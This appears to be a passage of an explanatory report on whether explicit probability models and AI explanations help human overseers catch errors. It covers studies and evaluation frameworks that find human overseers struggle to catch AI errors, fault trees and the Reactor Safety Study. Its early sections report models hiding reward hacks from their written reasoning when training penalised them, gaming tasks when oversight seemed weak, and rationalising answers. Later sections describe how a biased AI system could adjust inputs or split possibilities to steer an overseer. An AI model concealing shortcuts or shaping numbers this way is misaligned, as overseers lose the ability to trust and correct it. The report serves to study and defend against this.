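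Kirchner and colleagues warned that pressure on the reasoning itself, for example a penalty for mentioning such a shortcut, might teach a model to conceal its intentions. A later accident at Google produced evidence of this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

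If those features track the true number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. This evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

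Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" only in a model's final output. The phrase almost disappeared from the model's reasoning too, but the model kept copying answers from a variable with that name. When an AI judge replaced the word penalty, the model again became less open about the shortcut in both its reasoning and its output. The calculation shown in an explicit probability model is also part of the output, so a developer who grades only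 the calculation may still change what the reasoning behind it reveals.

Reasoning can become misleading even when the developer doesn't penalise the reasoning or any particular phrase. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The model learned to hack while writing reasoning about really solving the problem. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about the hack.

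Some models can also control what their written reasoning shows, and developers may not notice at first. Cheng points out that when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, nobody knew it had very strong control over its written reasoning, because the benchmark that measures this did not yet exist.

### How often the reasoning and the answer disagree

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) estimates how often models justify an answer after the fact by asking them separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, is apparently rationalising a preference for "yes". The measured rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode on. The paper also reports that models used subtly illogical steps to make a speculative answer to a hard mathematics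 problem look rigorously proved.

These low rates are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of inconsistency, and a consistent model can still leave out what influenced it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, test for such omissions by adding a cue to the question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If the model switches to D, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. The safety manager could run a similar test by sending the system two requests that are identical except that one mentions that the head of the company wants a recall. If the base probability is higher for that request and the model cites only comparable products, the displayed reason is incomplete.

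A test like this may give a different result if the model suspects someone is checking. In *why do models task game*, DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader was affected whether it gamed its tasks instead of doing the work properly.

### Stated probabilities and actual decisions

An overseer who receives a probability also needs to know whether the AI system acts on it. Sun and colleagues, whose test of decisions from given probabilities came up earlier, also asked models for a probability and for a decision in separate prompts. Each prompt contained past cases with known outcomes and one new case, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability and the best action. They then split the cost of a bad decision into two parts:

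total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Total regret is the extra expected cost of the model's action compared with the best action. Belief loss is the extra cost that would result from acting on the model's stated probability. The optimisation residual is total regret minus belief loss, and it can be negative.

In the recall example, a 60% threshold corresponds to a loss of 0.6 for a needless recall and 0.4 for a missed failure. Suppose the true probability of failure is 50%, but the system states 75% and, in a separate prompt, advises against a recall. At the true probability, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 with a recall and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 without one. Acting on the stated 75% would mean a recall, so the belief loss is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The actual advice avoided this extra loss, so the residual is −0.10 and the total regret is zero. The advice was right, but it can't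 have been based on the stated probability, which is above the recall threshold.

On simple problems, several leading models made no errors of either kind when they reasoned first. On harder ones, their losses came mainly from wrong probabilities. GPT-5.5 without reasoning also made many decisions that did not fit its stated probabilities. According to Sun and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2025) found that models whose stated uncertainty is well calibrated don't necessarily act consistently on it. Yamin and colleagues (2026), also summarised there, found that models tend to revert to their own preferences about which errors are worse instead of adopting the user's.

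Training can widen the gap between how good a model's decisions are and how accurate its stated probabilities are. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for good decisions, the decisions improved but the stated probabilities did not improve correspondingly. They suggest that the models may have learned to decide without using the probabilities. Rewarding only accurate probabilities did not reliably improve decisions. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on asking for answers in the format used during training. An organisation therefore can't assume that a system with an excellent record of recommendations also displays good probability models.

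### Fitting the numbers to the answer

These results suggest that if developers reward probability models for plausible-looking inputs, the system could settle on an answer first and then look for acceptable numbers that lead to it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with explicit probability models, but the arithmetic makes such numbers easy to find.

Suppose a fair reading of the records gives a base probability of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 2 for each of three reports. The odds of failure are then 1/19 × 8, or 0.42, which is a probability of 30%. A system biased toward a recall can raise the base probability to 8% and each ratio to 2.6, which gives just over 60%. Each change looks minor. Raising only the base probability would give 41%, and raising only one ratio would give 35%. A checker who asks whether each input is reasonable could approve all four and miss that they all err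 in the same direction. Having a program combine the numbers doesn't help, since it would use the adjusted ones.

*How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2022) simulated how much choice an explainer has in defending its own decisions. The simulation used records of 6,172 people in Florida whom COMPAS, a commercial scoring system, had rated for risk of reoffending. A justification named one or two features, such as the type of charge and the number of previous convictions, but could not use race, age or sex. It stated that people who shared those features had reoffended significantly more or less often than the whole group. In effect, the explainer chose a comparison group, as the recall system does when it sets a base probability.

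For 846 of the 1,235 test cases, or 68%, the explainer could find a valid-looking justification for calling the person high-risk and another for calling the same person low-risk. It could therefore defend most decisions from any system:

| How the system made its decisions | Decisions the explainer could defend |
|---|---|
| Original COMPAS scores | 91% |
| Perfect knowledge of who reoffended | 92% |
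| Ranking by race | 88% |
| At random | 83% |

The explainer searched many comparisons and showed only one, so it didn't have to invent any figures. The person who received the justification couldn't tell how many other comparisons it had tried. The simulation assumed, without testing this, that people would accept any justification that was simple, relevant and confirmed by the data.

Comparing cases was of limited help. Zhou and Joachims measured how often the people a justification could apply to had received the same decision. The average was 67% for the original scores and 61% for the system that ranked people by race. An auditor who saw only the 61% would have no reason to find it suspicious. A better test was to add race to the permitted features and see how much the figure rose. With justifications of up to three features, it rose from 62% to 92% for the racist system, but only from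 67% to 69% for the original scores. An auditor can run this test with a record of the cases and decisions, without any explanation from the decision-maker.

### When checking still catches a false model

An overseer can catch a false claim in the displayed calculation if the claim is checkable, even when the calculation did not produce the advice. Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, correctness matters more than understanding how the system reasoned.

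Checking works best for claims that the overseer can test against evidence the system doesn't control. If the system invents a test report, the manager can ask the laboratory for it. It also helps if the system can't predict which claims will be checked. Suppose each recommendation contains ten checkable inputs, one of them false, and the manager checks three at random after the system submits its model. The chance of catching the false input is 30% for one recommendation, and the chance of catching at least one false input over ten recommendations is about 97%. These checks would probably expose a system that fabricates evidence routinely, but a system that does so only in a single important case would go undetected 70% of the time.

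Checking works poorly against the adjusted recall model because the records may not show whether a ratio should be 2 or 2.6. The manager can fix the rules for assigning ratios in advance, along with the comparison group. The manager can also ask a second analyst to estimate the inputs without seeing the system's estimates. If the system's numbers differ from the analyst's in the direction that favors its advice across many recommendations, this is evidence of bias even when each number is defensible.

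Developers can also undo these protections by training the system on the results of the checks. The system that Wen and colleagues studied learned to write programs that passed simple tests, including new ones that evaluators wrote later, without being correct. An organisation should keep some checks out of training and reserve them for deciding whether to continue using the system.

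## Apartment prices: does seeing the formula help people catch its mistakes?

People can also miss mistakes in a formula that nobody designed to mislead them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing the formula helps. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Some saw the coefficients, while others saw only the formula's price estimate.

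### One formula, shown in four ways

The participants in the first experiment were 1,250 members of the public in the United States who did small paid tasks online. The apartments were real ones in New York, and everyone saw eight features of each, including its area and how many bedrooms and bathrooms it had. The researchers randomly varied whether the formula used all eight features or only area and number of bathrooms, and whether participants could see its coefficients. This produced four groups, and a fifth group had no formula. The two versions of the formula gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one, so the four groups with a formula differed almost only in what they saw of it.

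After ten practice apartments, each person judged twelve new ones. They first guessed what price the formula would give, then saw that price, and finally made their own estimate. The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two exposed a weakness in the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom however small the apartment was. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet (67 square metres), so the formula added $700,000 for its second and third bathrooms.

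The first three dollar columns below are averages for the ordinary apartments, and the last is for the invented one:

| What people saw | People | Error in guessing the formula's price | Gap between own estimate and formula's price | Error in own estimate | Estimate for three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
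| Eight features, coefficients visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No formula | 252 | – | – | $331,000 | – |

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at predicting its output. People who saw eight coefficients predicted the output less accurately than those who saw none.

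Being able to predict the formula didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple formula followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature version. All four groups did far better than people without a formula, but they would have done even better by copying the formula's prices.

Seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the formula's large mistakes, though the researchers had expected it to help. The formula's price for the three-bathroom apartment was far too high, and people's estimates stayed closer to it when the coefficients were visible (about $1.43 million on average) than when they were hidden (about $1.31 million). People who saw the coefficients also estimated the actual selling price of the real two-bathroom apartment less accurately than people who did not. People without any formula estimated that price more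 accurately than those who had one.

This mistake resembles the omitted factor in the recall example, since the formula didn't include whether the number of bathrooms made sense for the apartment. The $350,000 figure was on the screen, so anyone could have asked whether a third bathroom was worth that much in a small one-bedroom apartment, but most people apparently didn't.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, closer to typical American prices. The results were much the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain them.

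### Two changes that removed the difference

In the third experiment, 999 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a formula. They then saw its prices and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved using the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |formula's price − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a formula price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the simple formula and people who used the hidden eight-feature one. This time, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found no sign that seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the formula's large mistakes. But this experiment had a shorter practice phase and did not ask people to guess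 the formula's price, so making an estimate first may not be the only reason the result changed.

People also need to make their first estimates before they get used to the formula. In a pilot, people went through the apartments one at a time, estimating each price just before seeing the formula's. Those who saw the simple formula started giving first estimates close to its prices, probably because they had learned its coefficients. A safety manager who has read fifty of an AI system's recall models might likewise rely on the system's assumptions when making a first estimate for the next one.

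The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature formula. Half the participants saw a warning when an apartment was unusual, which pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The researchers also added a stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. These were the average estimates:

| Warning and coefficients | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
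|---|---|---|
| No warning, visible | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| No warning, hidden | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Warning, visible | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Warning, hidden | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the formula. With the warning, both those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't corrected the formula more, and the remaining differences between them were not statistically significant.

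Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the cause was information overload: the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment. Misplaced trust in the formula explains the results less well, because people who saw the coefficients didn't follow the formula more closely on ordinary apartments, and the warning that helped them was about the apartment, not the formula's accuracy. The researchers also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimates with their guess of the formula's price still on the screen. Those who understood the formula would have guessed higher, which could have pulled their final estimates up. But the fourth experiment left out the guess, and showing the coefficients still did harm.

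The evidence for overload is indirect, because nobody recorded what the participants looked at. The warning may also have led participants to think the researchers expected a lower estimate. And if the amount of information was the problem, showing eight coefficients should have done more harm than showing two. But in the first experiment, showing the coefficients raised the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment by about $120,000 with two features and $130,000 with eight. Perhaps any visible formula is enough to draw people's attention away from the apartment itself.

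### How far this applies to an overseer

The participants were lay people who received a flat fee, so they had little reason to study each apartment. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment with or without the formula. The formula was also much simpler than a model of a product failure. Participants had no evidence for its coefficients, so they could not investigate where the $350,000 came from, whereas the safety manager can look up the reports behind a likelihood ratio.

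The visible coefficients did help the researchers, who saw from them that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to create the three-bathroom apartment. This suggests that an explicit model may be more useful to someone who searches for its weaknesses in advance than to someone who has to judge one case quickly. An organisation could give these tasks to different people, and have those who search for weaknesses write warnings for those who judge cases.

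Nobody in these experiments tried to deceive the participants. In a blog post about a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) notes that a lender can choose which explanation to give for refusing a loan. Zhou and Joachims's simulated explainer chose its comparison groups in a similar way. If overload explains the participants' results, a deceptive adviser could also hide a weak assumption among accurate but unimportant details.

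### Explanations that make the answer easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer, and their table lists the apartment study as a case where the explanation didn't help people do this. People could use the coefficients to recompute the formula's price, but not to check whether it matched what the apartment was worth. Recent sales of similar apartments would have been more useful for that.

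Whether an explanation helps also depends on the question. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, in which an AI system recommends the nearest exit and draws a path to it. The path shows that the exit is reachable, but someone still has to find the paths to the other two to check that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if the system drew the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a manager choosing between a recall, a repair programme and further tests needs to see the calculation for each option.

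Another approach is to divide a claim into small checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this lets a person accept an AI system's claim without seeing inside the system. In one example, a conference organiser tests a claim that a schedule has no conflicts by checking individual room and speaker requirements. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. If the organiser checks 20 requirements and marks a satisfied requirement as violated 2% of the time, the chance of rejecting a sound schedule is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with language models in the organiser's role, so they did not measure how often people make such mistakes.

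*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 80 people judged whether difficult claims were true. Some read an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Others read ten Wikipedia passages. Both groups were right about three-quarters of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages.

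The averages concealed a large difference. The table shows how often people were right, with the claims divided by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict:

| What people saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
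| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. Adding the passages did not significantly help, even though people spent time reading them. Showing arguments for both sides, as in one round of a debate, reduced overreliance but made people less accurate on claims that the single explanation would have got right. When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. They would not have that clue with a probability model that was false but consistent.

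### Thinking before seeing the advice

The third apartment experiment suggests that overseers should form their own view first, and an experiment about food tests this more directly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. In the ordinary designs, people saw the advice immediately, and one of these designs also showed the system's confidence as a percentage when that confidence was low. In three other designs, people either decided before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it.

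When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With the designs that encouraged people to think, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI did much better than people using either kind of design, finding the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases. Adding the displayed percentage to the explanation made no significant difference.

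Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the thinking designs and 56% with the ordinary ones, so the gain on wrong advice seems to have come with a loss on right advice. The three thinking designs did not differ significantly from one another, so deciding first was not measurably better than waiting. People found the thinking designs more complex, and they tended to do worst on wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted most. An organisation that picks the design its staff prefer could therefore end up with one that leads them to miss more wrong advice.

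### Recent experiments with language models

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) also found that people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them catch errors. The study showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic, logic and factual questions in six formats. Some of the reasoning contained a single planted error, either a miscalculation or a false premise. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also raised more false alarms about correct reasoning, and had high trust in the reasoning but little willingness to check it. None of the formats was a probability model, but the results give reason not to assume that more structure helps people check reasoning.

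Missing steps seem to be especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people caught few of the omissions in flawed reasoning, possibly because readers fill the gaps themselves. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, and those who trusted the model more found fewer errors. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who examined language models' long reasoning found it overwhelming and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions. This fits the overload explanation of the apartment results.

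Showing people where each claim comes from doesn't necessarily change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an AI system's answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the system less than they did with an ordinary interface, but did not rely on it significantly less.

Numerical confidence also has problems. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), most people preferred a percentage to a label such as "high", but several changed their minds during the interview about what the number meant. Even so, in an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI system was more certain, while explaining its verdict or its uncertainty made no difference to their confidence. The number may also be a poor measure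 of accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that it reflects how firmly a model holds its answer more than whether the answer is right.

The clearest benefit comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which used an AI system's confidence to decide which cases people should see. People and the system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The system was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people 80.6%. The researchers ran the system 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, people were right 71.3% of the time and the system only 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the system raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

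Jain and colleagues then tried ten kinds of AI assistance. Showing the system's explanation, verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the system was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar contrast when people checked AI answers against documents. Relevant passages sped up their work without reducing its quality, while AI explanations made them faster but less accurate, because they relied on the AI too much. These results suggest showing the manager the test reports before the probability model's likelihood ratios, though neither study tested that.

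The potential gain depends on how often people are right and the system is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which had more than 420 participants, this happened on only 8.9% of items, and combining human and AI judgements improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The benefit of assistance can also fade with experience. As participants in the Google DeepMind study became better at checking facts, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that included the system's own conclusions made them less accurate.

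## Fault trees with missing branches

Like the apartment formula, a risk calculation can leave out something important without its readers noticing. To estimate the chance of an accident that has rarely or never happened, engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, and they may leave out one of those causes.

### How a fault tree works

The branches of a fault tree meet at "and" gates, where every cause must occur, and "or" gates, where any one is enough. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps but needs only one. It fails if the power fails or if both pumps fail. The chance that the power fails when needed is 0.1%, and the chance for each pump is 1%. If these failures are independent:

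- both pumps fail: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%
- the system fails: 1 − (0.999 × 0.9999) = 0.0011, or 0.11%

Now suppose the cables for both pumps run through one room, and there is a 0.2% chance that a fire there disables both. Adding this branch almost triples the chance of failure, to 0.31%. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives a real example from the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their cables were too close together.

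Writing out the tree and having a program multiply the probabilities does prevent one common mistake, which is overestimating the chance that several events will all happen. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people to estimate the chance that three spinners would all stop on black. If each spinner is half black, the answer is 12.5%. Fewer than half of the participants consistently rated the combination as no more likely than its least likely part, and the group as a whole greatly overestimated the combined probabilities.

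### Why a car won't start

In experiments published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches. They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many delays each type of problem caused. One group saw the full tree, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers warned every group that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

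People who saw a shortened tree should have moved the share of the missing branches into "all other problems". The researchers calculated the correct share from the answers of people who saw the full tree:

| Participants and tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
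| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People shifted most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. Students attributed 26.4% of the delays to the battery when they saw the full tree, but 43.2% when the starting system, ignition and mischief were missing. In a further study, people who saw shortened trees also judged that a car was less likely to fail to start. Omitting branches can therefore lower the estimate of the total risk as well as distort the shares.

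The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students. The groups of mechanics were small, but Ofir (2000) also found in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

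The "correct" shares come from other people's estimates, not repair records, so the experiments show that the tree changed people's answers but not which answers were closest to the truth. Forgetting may not explain the whole effect. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: that people don't think of causes they can't see, that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust the tree to include everything important. They concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that uncertainty about the branches can make it worse.

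A displayed model can mislead an overseer by directing attention to what it contains and away from what it omits. A safety manager who receives a recall model with three test reports will naturally ask whether those reports are sound. Without the model, the manager would have to think of the relevant evidence unaided and might remember the field inspection that the system left out. AuditForecast's stock forecasts similarly left out the ceasefire news.

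But everyone in the car experiments saw a tree of some kind, so the results don't show that an incomplete tree is worse than none. The apartment experiments come closer to showing this kind of harm, since having a formula helped people with ordinary apartments but hurt them with an unusual one. A manager could try to get the benefit without the harm by listing the causes and evidence they expect before opening the system's model.

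### Splitting a possibility into parts

The way a model divides up the possibilities can also change how likely they seem. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for description A, the theory gives the judged probability of A as opposed to B as:

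P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of a possibility ("unpacking" it) tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of evidence they had overlooked. Suppose a manager sees 3 units of support each for "the product will fail" and "the product will not fail", so the judged probability of failure is 50%. The system then describes failure as a leaking seal, a flat battery or a cracked casing, for which the manager sees 2.5, 1.5 and 1 units of support. Support for failure now totals 5, and its judged probability rises to 5/8, or 62.5%, which is above the 60% recall threshold. If the system had instead split "will not fail" into parts with a total support of 5, the judged probability of failure would have fallen to 37.5%.

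An AI system that favours a recall could therefore list many ways for the product to fail, all of them true, and put every safe outcome under one heading. Explicit arithmetic doesn't remove the bias if people estimate the branches by judgement, because a program would add up the inflated estimates. But if the numbers come from failure records, splitting failure into separate causes shouldn't change the total, since the counts for each cause add up to the count for all of them. The manager can check for the bias by comparing the system's total with the overall failure rate in the records.

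Tversky and Koehler found that the effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking how many of 100 comparable products would fail might therefore help, but the students in the car experiment also answered in numbers out of 100 and still didn't notice the missing branches.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1970s, the US government used fault trees to estimate the risk of a nuclear reactor accident. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing this risk with the risks of other disasters. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the three-year, $3 million project with Saul Levine, a government official. The final report, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), appeared in 1975. It combined fault trees with event trees, which work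 forward from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. According to the accompanying press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being fatally injured by a reactor accident.

After critics attacked the calculations, the commission appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the method was sound and that the study gave the most complete picture available of how reactor accidents could happen. The study had identified a check valve problem as the main contributor to core melt risk in one type of reactor, and work on the affected reactors had addressed it by 1978. The study had also shown that small coolant leaks, disturbances during operation and human errors contributed much of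 the risk, although the regulator's priorities did not yet reflect this.

The study's overall probabilities were much less reliable. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether these probabilities were too high or too low, but wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated". The study had too little data for many components and used some faulty statistical methods. It may have underestimated common-cause failures, but it also gave operators too little credit for adapting during an accident. The reviewers couldn't determine how far these errors offset each other.

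Overconfidence may also have narrowed the ranges in the Reactor Safety Study. According to Slovic and colleagues, when people give a range they believe has a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value falls outside it 20–50% of the time instead of 2%. They write that the study set its ranges with the same sort of procedure.

Outsiders struggled to check the study's calculations, even though they were written down. Lewis and colleagues called the report "inscrutable" and found it very difficult to trace any calculation from beginning to end. It was often unclear whether a number came from data, a model or somebody's judgement. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), in which the government's own regulatory staff examined a draft, had already suggested explaining the methods and results better. A long explicit model can therefore be hard to check,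 even for experts.

Most of the policymakers and members of the public who looked at the study read only its executive summary. Lewis and colleagues found that the summary described the report poorly, understated the consequences of accidents and gave too little emphasis to the uncertainty. The summary gained authority from the model but left out many of the model's qualifications.

In January 1979, the commission's chairman sent Congress a policy statement in response (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send out future copies only with the Lewis review attached. But it supported wider use of the method, especially for comparing designs and ranking possible accidents, where many errors in the absolute numbers matter less.

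Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after coolant escaped through a stuck valve and operators misdiagnosed the problem. The study had identified both small leaks like this one and human error as important causes of accidents. One accident can't validate the study's numbers, but it suggests that the ranking of causes was useful even though the headline probability was not.

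EPRI, the power industry's research institute, had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* reports that the two groups agreed on most issues, which suggests that independent experts can find many of the same faults in an explicit model. But the groups disagreed about the overall figures. EPRI argued that the study had probably overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by a factor of less than four.

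Later risk studies of individual plants also excluded some causes by assumption. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that such studies assume ageing causes no damage and reactor pressure vessels can't fail, even though a weakened vessel had forced one plant to close. Readers can challenge such assumptions if the model states them, but a model won't state an assumption about a cause that nobody thought of.

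### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to allow for unknown faults. A calculated risk is only the probability of the event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The symbol "|" means "given". Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then:

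P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. More work on the original calculation would hardly change the answer unless it also made a flaw less likely.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic for many arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. They also discuss an argument of about 30 steps that a particle collider had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the stated risk. The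 collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the safety argument. Any surviving observers would see only a record of survival, even in a universe where such disasters happen. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flawed argument doesn't necessarily understate the risk.

The researchers distinguish between flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They understood the relevant theory, so a better reviewer might have caught the omission. By contrast, Lord Kelvin estimated in the 19th century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not account for heat from radioactivity because nobody had discovered radioactivity yet, so no reviewer at the time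 could have supplied the missing branch.

One objection is that extra uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but point out that when the stated figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. A harder problem is that nobody knows P(X|not A), the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the corrected risk in the example would be only about two in a billion.

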